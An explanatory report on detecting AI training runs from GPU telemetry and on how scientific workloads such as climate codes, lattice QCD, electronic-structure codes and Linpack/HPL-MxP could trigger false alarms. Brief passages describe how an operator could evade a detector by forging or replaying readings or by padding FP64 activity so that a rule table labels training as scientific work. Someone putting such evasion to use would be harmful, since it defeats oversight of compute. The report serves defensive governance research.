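# Scientific computing as a source of false alarms when detecting AI training

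## What is a training detector, and what counts as a false positive?

A training detector is a procedure that takes readings from computer hardware and classifies the work on that hardware as AI training or as something else. Training means adjusting a model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a dataset, and inference means using the finished model. Both run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia, which do many simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Scientists use the same chips to simulate the climate, the motion of molecules and the behaviour of subatomic particles. The readings, or telemetry, include power, utilisation, memory, temperature, clock speed and traffic, but not the program or its data. Most of the direct evidence on whether such readings can distinguish training from a simulation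 dates from 2026 and comes from single chips, single servers or simulated data.

### Who wants training detected

The demand for training detectors comes first from rules on large training runs. From October 2023 until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of a run's total size). Such a threshold does little unless someone can notice an unreported run, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) begins its case for detection with this point.

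A cloud company could run the detector. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that firms which rent out computing should keep records and verify what their customers do, much as banks check suspicious transfers. Customers would declare what they mean to run, the provider would classify each job from readings such as power draw and network use, and staff would follow up where the classifier was unsure. The paper says providers can "likely" use observable properties to distinguish scientific computing on AI chips from AI training. It also warns that an error rate of even 5% may be too high in practice, because of the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

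International agreements on AI would give rival states, a third party, an interest in detecting training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that such states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless each can check the other. They divide this task into checking the chip uses that a state has declared and looking for uses that it has not, and a detector serves mainly the second purpose. They consider uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. Regulating hardware is attractive partly because few chips are relevant to advanced AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and infer that rules on them need hardly affect anything except AI. That inference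 holds for phones and cars, but a supercomputing centre that simulates the weather may own exactly these chips.

### One training step

Training repeats one cycle, the step, thousands or millions of times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of examples through the model and measures how wrong the outputs are. This is nearly all matrix multiplication, and the chip draws a lot of power. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, sampled each GPU's power ten times a second during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and found a short interval of high power during the forward pass. Memory also fills during this phase, because the chip keeps intermediate results, called activations, for the next one.

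The backward pass then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. A typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so the backward pass lasts longer, and Wang and colleagues found its power more variable. Memory use stays nearly level, at least in the set-up that *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2024) examined, where some of the training data structures are stored outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari argue from the number of multiplications that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text, and that no disguise can remove the extra energy use without removing the learning. This is a sound argument for telling training from inference, but it doesn't help separate training from a simulation, which has no forward pass to compare against and may use any amount of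 energy.

A large run splits each batch over many chips, and each chip computes a gradient from its share of the examples. The chips combine these gradients through an all-reduce, a network operation that sums a quantity over all chips and returns the total to each of them. The amount of data to combine is the number of parameters times the bytes per value (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026), so 70 billion parameters at two bytes each require 140 gigabytes at every exchange. During the exchange, network traffic rises sharply and power falls because the chips are waiting. Estimates of the fall differ. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that absorbs such swings, gives a fall of 80% for Nvidia's H100, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a fall of about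 30%, in a model adopted from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) in which computing fills 55 to 80% of each cycle.

The optimiser update ends the training step by applying the summed gradient to the parameters. During the update, the chip does little arithmetic but reads and writes a lot of memory. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the update on an Nvidia H200 as a brief, deep dip in power, and they consider it the most recognisable part of training.

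Real training runs are less regular than this. Many operators repeat the forward and backward passes several times before each update (gradient accumulation), which lengthens the cycle. Runs also pause occasionally to save a copy of the model, and power drops to a plateau. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) lists other causes of idle time, including slow storage and an uneven division of work between chips. A dip in power is therefore weak evidence of a gradient exchange, and even weaker evidence of learning.

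Numeric precision, the number of bits a program uses per number, can also help distinguish AI training from simulation if a monitor can detect it. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and FP16 and BF16 use 16 each. BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes than FP16 but is less accurate. AI work tends to use the shorter formats, while many simulations rely on FP64, although some use shorter formats too.

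### Where a monitor can sit

The closest place to take measurements is on the chip itself. Nvidia's built-in management library, NVML, reports a chip's basic counters, and Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. None of them shows the number format or the traffic on the direct links between chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, in machines with one to eight chips, and fitted a random forest (a vote among several hundred decision trees) to the labelled recordings. Reading the counters once a second does not slow the monitored job, but it is too infrequent to resolve a cycle that lasts about a second, so the classifier has to rely mostly on levels and slower changes. The operator also controls the software that reads the counters,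 and could forge the readings or replay a recording of an innocent job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing and memory measurements for settings where neither the host computer nor the chip can be trusted.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200. It took ten million samples a second for five seconds at a time while the chip ran seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. The probe registers only changes in power faster than about 34 cycles a second, not the steady level, so their detector works from the shape of the signal. An auditor can own such a probe, which makes its readings much harder to forge, but someone must have physical access to the monitored hardware. Because the experiment used a single chip, there was no exchange of gradients between chips to record.

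A meter on the building's supply is the least intrusive of these detectors and the least specific. Kimpson and colleagues search its readings for the rhythm of the training step, roughly one cycle a second, and follow that rhythm as it drifts. Their method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. All their detection results come from simulated power traces. On a single real chip, an Nvidia A100 drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts, because a lone chip never has to wait for others. They note that the method finds a periodic schedule but cannot establish that training produced it. Training can also produce different power patterns at the building's meter. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes periodic dips, bursts with short idle gaps, and a sustained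 square wave.

Baker and colleagues also discuss network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Those read content, so they fall outside telemetry.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a hypothetical computing centre runs 100 jobs, 10 of which train a model, and a detector raises 18 alarms.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not training | 9 | 81 | 90 |
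| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of training that the detector classifies as training, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training work that it classifies as training, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all monitored work that is training, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that training caused, here 9 of 18, or 50%, so an inspector who followed up every alarm would waste half of the visits.

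The positive predictive value is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. It changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same. If 50 of the 100 jobs were training, the same d and f would give 45 correct alarms and 5 wrong ones, raising the value from 50% to 90%. Accuracy, the share of all jobs classified correctly, is the main figure in several of these studies, but it can be high even when many alarms are wrong. It is 90% in the table, and a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 90%.

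A false-positive rate also needs a unit, such as a five-minute window or a whole day. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run raise an alarm. A day has 288 such windows, so a site that never runs large training would raise about three false alarms a day. They therefore combine the windows into one verdict per day, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. The choice of threshold depends on who bears the consequences of a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false positives than a cloud company that could lose customers.

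### False positives and out-of-scope training

A false positive is work that is not training but that the detector classifies as training, such as a simulation. Out-of-scope training is real training, correctly detected, that the rule is not meant to cover. Of the nine correct alarms in the table, perhaps eight come from research groups fitting small networks to their own measurements, and only one comes from a run above the rule's threshold. The detector is right about those eight, but an inspector will find nothing that the rule covers. Both kinds of alarm waste an inspector's time and worry a scientist, and a critic of monitoring could fairly add them together and conclude that 17 of the 18 alarms do not lead to a run that the rule covers.

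Better recognition of simulations would reduce the nine false positives but not the eight, which really are training. Dismissing those eight would take an estimate of each job's size. Heim and colleagues treat this as a separate task, compute accounting, and point out that the total computing a customer has used sets an upper limit on any single job. Billing records may therefore settle some cases without any telemetry.

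Published studies differ on which training should trigger an alarm, so their error rates are hard to compare. Rahman and Tajdari include all training, even of small image classifiers, so they count an alarm on a modest academic run as correct. Kimpson and colleagues simulate an innocent site that already has four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background. An alarm triggered by one of these jobs would count toward their false-alarm rate, although the job would be out-of-scope training in the sense used here.

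Five kinds of scientific work matter most for these errors. Climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into cells and step the equations of fluid motion forward in time. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces between atoms and moves each atom in many tiny steps. Lattice field theory computes how quarks and gluons interact on a four-dimensional grid, largely by solving very large systems of linear equations. Linpack, the benchmark behind the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, solves one dense system of linear equations as fast as the machine allows. Alarms on any of these four would be false positives. Scientific model training fits neural networks to data such as weather records or protein structures. It is AI training, so an alarm on it is correct even when the run falls far below any threshold.

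## Which scientific programs load a chip the way training does?

Training loads a chip with dense matrix multiplication in low-precision number formats. Most simulations instead spend more time moving numbers between the chip's memory and its arithmetic units than calculating with them. Electronic-structure codes, which calculate how electrons are arranged in molecules and solids, come closest to training because they do much of their work by multiplying dense matrices. Climate and fluid codes, lattice field theory and molecular dynamics resemble training less, although there are few single-chip measurements of them.

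### Arithmetic per byte

The roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson published in 2009, puts a number on this difference. It describes a program by its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from the chip's main memory. It describes a chip by its peak arithmetic speed P and its memory bandwidth B, the bytes per second that memory can deliver. A program with arithmetic intensity I can run no faster than

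min(P, B × I).

The limit rises in a straight line as I increases, then stays flat once I reaches P/B. A program with I below P/B is memory-bound, since faster arithmetic units would not help it, and a program with I above P/B is compute-bound.

*Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes a second for Nvidia's A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. It lists peak speeds of 9.7 trillion FLOP a second in FP64 and 311.9 trillion in FP16 on the chip's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. The corner therefore lies at about 6.2 FLOP per byte in FP64 and about 200 in FP16 on the tensor cores.

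A simple grid code can model heat spreading through a block of metal. At every time step it replaces the value in each cell with a weighted sum of the old value and the values in the six neighbouring cells. Each update takes eight FLOP, made up of five additions to sum the neighbours, two multiplications by the weights and one addition to combine the products. If the chip keeps recently used values in its cache, a small and fast memory beside the arithmetic units, each cell needs one 8-byte read from main memory and one 8-byte write. The arithmetic intensity is then 8/16 = 0.5 FLOP per byte. The A100's memory can move 1,555 billion bytes a second, so the chip can run the code at no more than 1,555 × 0.5 ≈ 780 billion FLOP a second, 8% of its FP64 peak.

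Multiplying two blocks of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers and adding the product to a third block takes 1,024³ multiplications and as many additions, about 2.1 billion FLOP. If all three blocks fit in the cache, the chip reads three blocks and writes one, a total of 34 megabytes in FP64. The arithmetic intensity is 64, ten times the value at the corner, so the arithmetic units can run at full speed. In FP16 the blocks are a quarter of the size and the intensity is 256, just above the corner for tensor cores.

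Cankur applied the model to 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center whose GPU nodes hold four A100s each. Every ten seconds, the machine records the share of cycles in which the memory and each type of arithmetic unit were active. Multiplying these shares by the chip's peak rates gives an estimate of the FLOP performed and the bytes moved. By this estimate, 81% of the jobs were memory-bound in FP64. This figure alone doesn't separate simulations from AI, because a training job that uses no FP64 has an FP64 intensity of zero and would also count as memory-bound. But Cankur found similar proportions for the other number formats.

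The compute-bound fifth does not look much like training either. Cankur scored each job's utilisation over time on a scale where 0 is constant activity and values near 1 are short peaks in long quiet stretches. The median was 0.89 for compute-bound jobs and 0.53 for memory-bound ones. Because arithmetic intensity is a ratio, it can be high even for a chip that is idle most of the time. In a separate set of recordings from 2023, machine-learning jobs clustered around 0.2. Cankur identified those jobs from words such as "pytorch" and "epoch" in their launch commands, a rough method that misses some AI jobs and does not distinguish training from inference.

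### Grids in space and in space-time

A climate or fluid code works like the heat example but tracks many more quantities. At each time step, it reads pressure, velocity and temperature from each cell's neighbours, computes what flows across each face and updates the cell. It does more arithmetic per cell than the heat example, but it also reads more data, so its arithmetic intensity usually stays well below the corner.

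FP64 is common in this family. *First Experiences in Performance Benchmarking with the New SPEChpc 2021 Suites* (2022) counted the instructions that small scientific benchmark programs executed on Intel processors without GPUs. FP64 arithmetic made up 52% of the instructions in a fluid solver, 42% in a heat-conduction code and 22% in a code for compressible gases, and none of the three used any FP32. The programmer chooses the number format, so these codes would probably use FP64 on a GPU too. But some weather models now run in FP32, so a test for FP64 would miss them.

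A program with low arithmetic intensity can still draw a lot of power. Karimi, Maiterth and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale*, tested an AMD MI250X GPU on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using a synthetic program whose arithmetic intensity they could set. The GPU, which has a limit of 560 watts, drew 380 watts at 1/16 FLOP per byte, 540 watts at 4, and about 420 watts at much higher values. Power peaks when the memory and arithmetic units are both fully busy. On this curve, a grid code at 0.5 FLOP per byte would draw between 380 and 540 watts and a matrix multiplication at 64 would draw about 420, so the grid code could draw as much power or more. But real matrix programs can draw more power than the synthetic one. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*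 (2026) recorded the matrix program Linpack running at the power limit of a later AMD chip, the MI300A.

Most of the real work on Frontier draws less power. Karimi and colleagues analysed three months of telemetry from all jobs on the machine, whose GPUs draw about 90 watts when idle.

| Power per GPU | Share of GPU hours | What Karimi and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 W | 29.8% | Waiting for the network, storage or slow memory access |
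| 200–420 W | 49.5% | Limited by memory bandwidth |
| 420–560 W | 19.5% | Limited by arithmetic speed |
| Above 560 W | 1.1% | Short boosts above the rated limit |

The inferences in the last column come from matching power levels to the benchmarks, because the telemetry didn't include counts of arithmetic or memory traffic. When the researchers sorted jobs by scientific field, some fields clustered at high power, others at low or medium power, and some spread across several bands. A monitor that treated everything above 420 watts as suspect would therefore flag about a fifth of Frontier's GPU hours, concentrated in particular fields.

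Lattice field theory also works on a grid, with time as the fourth dimension. Its main loop solves linear equations by applying the same operator repeatedly until the answer settles. The operator combines each site with its eight neighbours. In its common Wilson form it takes 1,320 FLOP per site and reads or writes 360 numbers: 24 from each neighbour, 18 for each of the eight matrices that connect the site to its neighbours, and 24 for the result. Those numbers take up 2,880 bytes in FP64, so the operator does 0.46 FLOP per byte. In FP32 it does 0.92. Both ratios are far below the A100's corner.

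Memory limits the solver's speed, so lattice physicists use shorter number formats to make it faster. Many codes run most iterations in FP32, or with the data stored in 16 bits, and use FP64 only to correct the result. A monitor looking for short number formats would find them in these codes. But the matrices are only 3 by 3, and the codes normally multiply them in the ordinary arithmetic units, which leaves the tensor cores idle. Cankur sorts jobs by number format and bottleneck, not by field of physics, so the Perlmutter data don't show typical utilisation or power for lattice codes.

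### Molecular dynamics

At each step, a molecular dynamics program first uses a list of neighbours to compute the forces between nearby atoms. It then adds the long-range electric forces, usually with a fast Fourier transform on a grid, and moves every atom a tiny distance. The short-range forces need dozens of FLOP for each pair of atoms but only a few stored coordinates, so they depend more on arithmetic speed than a grid code does. The Fourier transform depends more on memory because it moves a lot of data. Widely used GPU codes such as GROMACS compute the forces mainly in FP32 and probably show little FP64 or tensor-core activity.

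Each step also takes much less time than a step of a large training run. A simulation that covers 100 nanoseconds a day in steps of 2 femtoseconds runs about 580 steps a second. A monitor that reads NVML once a second therefore averages over hundreds of steps and records a nearly steady level, as it would for many training runs on a single chip.

There is little direct evidence. Rahman and Tajdari included an n-body simulation and a fast Fourier transform among their scientific programs. These resemble the two halves of a molecular dynamics step, but running them separately does not reproduce how a molecular dynamics program alternates between them and updates its neighbour lists.

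### Electronic structure

VASP, a materials-science code, is the best-measured program in the four families. It starts from a guess at how the electrons are distributed, solves for their quantum states in the electric field that this distribution produces, computes a new distribution from those states, and repeats until the old and new distributions agree. Most of the work is Fourier transforms and dense linear algebra. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) analyses 32,322 VASP jobs on Perlmutter from March 2025. VASP accounted for at least a fifth of the machine's GPU jobs that month, more than any other program.

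Nine in ten of the VASP jobs reached a peak GPU utilisation above 82%. This resembles training but is weak evidence of a similar load, because utilisation is the share of time in which any code is running on the chip, however few of its units the code occupies, and a high peak is easier to reach than a high average. Memory use and power draw differ more from training. Only 5% of the jobs ever filled more than 34% of the GPU's memory, whereas developers training large models usually choose batches that fill most of it. Average power was above 107 watts in nine jobs out of ten and above 220 watts in only one out of twenty. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) gives the rating of Perlmutter's A100s as 400 watts, so a typical VASP job averages between a quarter and a little over half of the rated power.

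These averages may understate how hard the busy chips work. Oztop and colleagues average over every GPU assigned to a job, and Perlmutter normally assigns all four GPUs in a node even to a user who needs one. Cankur found that about half of the jobs with very uneven GPU use left three-quarters of their GPUs underused. A VASP job that loads one GPU heavily and leaves three idle would count as a low-power job in these statistics, but a detector that classified each chip separately would receive one busy trace and three idle ones.

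Averages also hide changes over time. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared LSMS, another materials code, with inference on an 8-billion-parameter language model, both on AMD's MI300X. LSMS kept the GPU near its idle power of about 170 watts most of the time and drove it above its rated limit in short bursts. Only the inversion of dense matrices ran on the GPU, and the CPU did the rest. An iteration took tens of seconds, compared with a few seconds for the language model. LSMS thus alternates between high and low power, as training does, but much more slowly than the roughly one-second step of a large training run. The pattern also depends on the machine. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU, the GPU accounted for most of the energy LSMS used, according to *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025), although it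 still idled between calculations.

Electronic-structure codes that have given up FP64 resemble training most closely. *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* (2022) simulated coronavirus spike proteins in water on 1,100 of Perlmutter's nodes, with a method that splits one huge, mostly empty matrix into many dense ones. The 4,400 A100s in those nodes could reach only about 4% of exascale (10^18 FLOP a second) in ordinary FP64, and at most 1.37 × 10^18 FLOP a second with their tensor cores in FP16. To reach exascale, the code must have run those cores at 73% of their peak or more. Much AI training also multiplies dense matrices in FP16 on tensor cores, but the code lacks the rest of the training step, particularly the optimiser update.

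### Training-like intensity in programs that do not train

A monitor that flagged every program whose arithmetic intensity was typical of training could raise false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari measured a reference set of training runs on an Nvidia H100 NVL, then 286 configurations that did no training, chosen as likely corner cases. Of these 286, 101 (35.3%) fell within the training runs' range.

All 286 were AI programs. 115 processed prompts through language models, 95 classified images with convolutional networks, and 30 generated text one piece at a time. The others ran image-recognition transformers, models in altered number formats, or only the forward pass of training. Prompt processing in FP32 matched the arithmetic intensity of training almost exactly, since it uses the same multiplications on similar blocks. Text generation was memory-bound because the chip has to reread stored results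 for each new piece of text.

The 35.3% shows that high arithmetic intensity alone cannot establish that a chip is training a model. It is not a false-positive rate for simulations, and it does not estimate the rate for ordinary inference either, since the researchers looked for difficult cases. A dense-matrix chemistry code should have a similarly high arithmetic intensity for the same reason, whereas the calculations above put grid and lattice codes far outside that range. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a monitor needs to track how the readings change over time.

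### The double-precision counter

AI work tends to avoid FP64, so a counter of FP64 activity looks like an easy way to tell scientific computing from AI training. None of the nine basic NVML counters that Rahman and Tajdari read shows FP64 activity, but Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager, a separate monitoring tool, reports it. In Cankur's data from Perlmutter, 44% of jobs made significant use of FP64 and no other arithmetic format.

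The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* turns these counters into a published rule table. The institute built it for a dashboard that shows researchers how well they are using their GPUs, not for governance, but a simple training detector might well look like this. The table has twelve labels, and the first rule that matches decides. The rules that matter here come in this order, after a check for idle chips:

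| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tensor-heavy compute | Tensor cores active in at least 50% of cycles, processors in at least 60% |
| 3 | Tensor compute | Tensor cores at least 15%, processors at least 40% |
| 4 | FP64 / HPC compute | FP64 units at least 20%, processors at least 50% |
| 6 | Memory-bound | Memory at least 50%, processors below 50% |
| 7 | Compute-heavy | Processors at least 80% |
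| 8 | Compute-active | Processors at least 50% |

Rule 4 correctly labels a program that does a lot of FP64 arithmetic per byte in the ordinary FP64 units, but it misses the heat example. Memory limits the heat example to 8% of the A100's FP64 peak, and that peak counts a multiplication fused with an addition as two FLOP in one cycle. Even if the program fused none of its operations, the FP64 units would be active in only about 16% of cycles, below the required 20%. The counter for processor activity includes threads that are waiting for memory, so this textbook simulation, which runs entirely in FP64, might well get the label "compute-heavy", which fits training just as well.

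Lowering the FP64 threshold to 5% would fix this case, but it would not help programs that use little FP64. Molecular dynamics programs and lattice solvers that run in FP32 would match neither the tensor rules nor the FP64 rule, so they would get one of the general labels. This is harmless if only the tensor labels trigger an alarm, but a rule that treated the absence of FP64 as a sign of AI would flag them all.

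Tensor cores cause the more serious errors. The exascale protein simulation would match rule 2 while it multiplied its matrices, and the institute explains that label as deep-learning training or large-scale inference. FP64 codes can match the tensor rules too, because the A100's tensor cores also multiply FP64 matrices, at up to 19.5 trillion FLOP a second, and Oztop and colleagues describe the counter as covering activity in any tensor pipeline. An FP64 chemistry code that ran its matrix products on the tensor cores for 15% of cycles would be labelled "tensor compute", because that rule comes before the FP64 rule in the table. On Perlmutter, 18% of jobs used both FP64 and tensor cores. That is an upper limit on the share at risk of this error, because Cankur counted a type of unit as used once its average activity reached around half a percent, and the group may include some real AI work.

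Moving the FP64 rule to the top would protect these users, but a developer could then hide a training run by keeping the FP64 units busy with meaningless arithmetic for 20% of cycles, and the table would label the run as scientific. This padding doesn't work when the tensor rules come first. A counter that separated tensor-core activity by number format would be a better fix, because it would identify FP64 matrix products without making the padding effective. The FP16 chemistry code would still look like AI.

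The table below compares each family with training a large model. "Unknown" means that no measurement or calculation above is enough to decide.

| Family | Arithmetic intensity | Number format | Peak utilisation | Memory in use | Power | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and fluid codes | Different | Different, unless in FP32 | Unknown | Unknown | Similar in a synthetic test | Calculation from Cankur's chip figures; *First Experiences in Performance Benchmarking with the New SPEChpc 2021 Suites*; Karimi and colleagues |
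| Molecular dynamics | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only partial stand-ins, in Rahman and Tajdari |
| Lattice field theory | Different | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Calculation from Cankur's chip figures |
| Electronic structure in FP64 | Unknown | Different, but may use tensor cores | Similar | Different | Different | Oztop and colleagues for VASP; Jain and colleagues for LSMS |
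| Electronic structure in FP16 | Similar | Similar | Similar | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred from *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* |

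## Why is the Linpack benchmark a hard case?

Linpack, like AI training, consists almost entirely of dense matrix multiplication. Few groups run codes like the FP16 protein simulation, but most large computing centres run Linpack. Its mixed-precision version, HPL-MxP, uses the same number formats and matrix units as training. A monitor that follows a chip for several hours should still be able to distinguish either benchmark from training, because the benchmarks' work changes steadily over a run. Stress tests that repeat one matrix multiplication for days are harder to distinguish from training.

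### What Linpack does and who runs it

High Performance Linpack (HPL), the version that supercomputers run, solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b, in which A is an N by N matrix of random FP64 numbers. The score is the number of FLOP needed to solve the system divided by the run time. TOP500 (2026), which ranks supercomputers by this score twice a year, put LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, first in June. LineShine has no GPUs, so a GPU monitor would collect no data from it. But Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is a cloud system built from Nvidia H100s, which companies also use to train language models.

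Centres use Linpack to test machines as well as to rank them. They commonly require a minimum score before they accept a new machine from its vendor. After a repair, engineers often run a small version on the affected nodes, because it loads the arithmetic units and memory heavily and checks its own answer, which exposes many faults.

HPL factorises A into a lower-triangular matrix L and an upper-triangular matrix U, whose product is A with some of its rows reordered. With L and U in hand, finding x takes comparatively little work. The factorisation moves across the matrix in strips of N_B columns and repeats four operations:

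1. Factorise the leftmost strip, the panel, dividing each column by its largest remaining entry to limit rounding errors (pivoting).
2. Send the panel to the other chips and swap rows to match the pivots.
3. Solve a small triangular system to obtain the matching strip of U along the top.
4. Multiply the two strips together and subtract the product from the rest of the matrix (the trailing update).

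The program then starts again on the remaining matrix, which has N_B fewer rows and columns. If n rows remain, the trailing update takes about 2n²N_B FLOP and the panel about nN_B². *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes record runs on Aurora, an Intel-based supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. In the FP64 run, N was about 28.8 million and N_B was 384, so the first trailing update took about 150,000 times as many FLOP as the first panel. Adding up the updates for all the strips gives the standard operation count, (2/3)N³.

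The update is also compute-bound. If a chip works through it in blocks of N_B by N_B, the arithmetic intensity is N_B/16, or 24 FLOP per byte, calculated as for the matrix product in the previous section. This is about four times the A100's corner in FP64. As expected for a compute-bound workload, Linpack reached the power limit of AMD's MI300A.

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) must use FP64 throughout, but a version tuned for the A100 would run its matrix products on the tensor cores. It would therefore probably fall under "tensor-heavy compute" in the Kempner Institute's table.

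### The mixed-precision version, step by step

HPL-MxP, formerly HPL-AI, solves the same kind of system as HPL to the same accuracy, but does most of the arithmetic in shorter number formats. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes the method. The program first generates a matrix that needs no pivoting, so it avoids row swaps. It then factorises the matrix in low precision, with FP16 as the minimum for the factors L and U, and uses them to compute a first estimate of x.

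This estimate is too inaccurate to count as a solution, so the program improves it by iterative refinement. The program computes the residual, b − Ax, in FP64 to measure how far off the estimate is, then uses L and U to find a correction, and repeats. The recommended procedure, GMRES, builds each correction from several successive vectors, which makes it more stable than applying the corrections one at a time. A run is invalid if it needs more than 50 iterations or if its final error exceeds HPL's limit.

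| Step | Usual format | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise the panel and solve the triangular systems | FP32 | None |
| Trailing update | FP16 or BF16 | Matrix products in the forward and backward passes |
| First estimate of x | Low precision | None |
| Iterative refinement | FP64 | None |

The trailing update is the step that matters for a training detector. Dongarra and Luszczek explain that Nvidia chips can multiply the 16-bit strips and accumulate the result in 32 bits much faster than they can handle longer formats. Much AI training uses the same operation. *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) attributes most of the speed-up over HPL to the lower precision of the off-diagonal blocks, which include the trailing update.

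The online reference page *HPL-MxP* treats the score as essentially a measure of tensor-core throughput. Halving the number of bits in the update roughly doubles the score without changing the problem or the accuracy of the answer. Entries using 8-bit formats began to appear around November 2025, and the rules now require at least 16 bits.

Refinement is the only step that requires FP64, but it is a poor marker of the benchmark. Each iteration takes on the order of N² operations, so at Aurora's scale even 50 iterations would add only a few millionths to the FLOP count. They take a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because they move a lot of data and, as Dongarra and Luszczek note, require all the chips to synchronise. On Aurora, the CPUs carried out the refinement, so a monitor reading only the GPUs' counters would have registered BF16 and FP32 arithmetic and little or no FP64.

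### Two runs on Aurora

The run time is the operation count divided by the published speed. TOP500's entry for Aurora lists N and the speed for the FP64 run, and Goto and colleagues give both for HPL-MxP.

| | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, with six GPUs each | 9,234 | 9,500 |
| N | 28,773,888 | 57,693,696 |
| Operations, (2/3)N³ | 1.588 × 10^22 | 1.280 × 10^23 |
| Measured speed, per second | 1.012 × 10^18 | 1.164 × 10^19 |
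| Run time | About 15,700 s, or 4 h 22 min | About 11,000 s, or 3 h 3 min |

The mixed-precision run did eight times as many operations as the double-precision run in 70% of the time. Its matrix had twice as many rows and columns, but each entry took two bytes instead of eight, so both matrices occupied about 6.6 petabytes. The HPL-MxP time includes refinement, since the score is the standard operation count divided by the whole time to solution.

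Other TOP500 entries imply similar durations. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took about 1 hour 45 minutes for its Linpack run of November 2024, and LineShine took four and a half hours. Small runs are much shorter. The sample output in SCC23 Benchmarking's *HPL rules and validation*, written for a student competition, shows a matrix with 102,144 rows solved in under nine minutes. The competition sets no minimum run time.

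### A step that keeps getting shorter

Both benchmarks repeat a cycle, as training does. On Aurora, the FP64 run had N/N_B = 74,932 steps, and the mixed-precision run had 37,561 because it used strips 1,536 columns wide. Steps averaged about 0.2 seconds in the FP64 run and 0.3 seconds in the mixed-precision run. They get much shorter as a run progresses, because the trailing update shrinks with the square of the remaining matrix's width.

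Suppose that the machine computes at its average speed throughout. The first trailing update of the mixed-precision run takes 2N²N_B ≈ 1.02 × 10^19 operations, which at 1.164 × 10^19 a second lasts 0.88 seconds. This is close to the roughly one-second step of a large training run. At constant speed, the length of a step after a time t in a run of total length T is proportional to (1 − t/T)^(2/3), which gives these values:

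| Time since the start | Step length, HPL | Step length, HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 s | 0.88 s |
| 1 hour | 0.53 s | 0.67 s |
| 2 hours | 0.42 s | 0.43 s |
| 3 hours | 0.29 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 hours | 0.12 s | Finished |

These are approximations because the real machine's speed varied. In the mixed-precision run, Goto and colleagues measured a short warm-up, a long plateau and then a gradual decline. In the FP64 run, matrix multiplication took most of the time at first. As the matrix shrank, the time spent on the update fell faster than the time spent on row swaps, until the swaps took longer and the speed dropped.

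Over hours, this profile is quite unlike training, where every step processes a batch of similar size and takes about as long as the one before. But the mixed-precision run's step shortens by only about 2% in the first five minutes, so a single five-minute window from early in the run might contain the rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for. A detector that compared the first hour with the second, however, would find the step about a third shorter.

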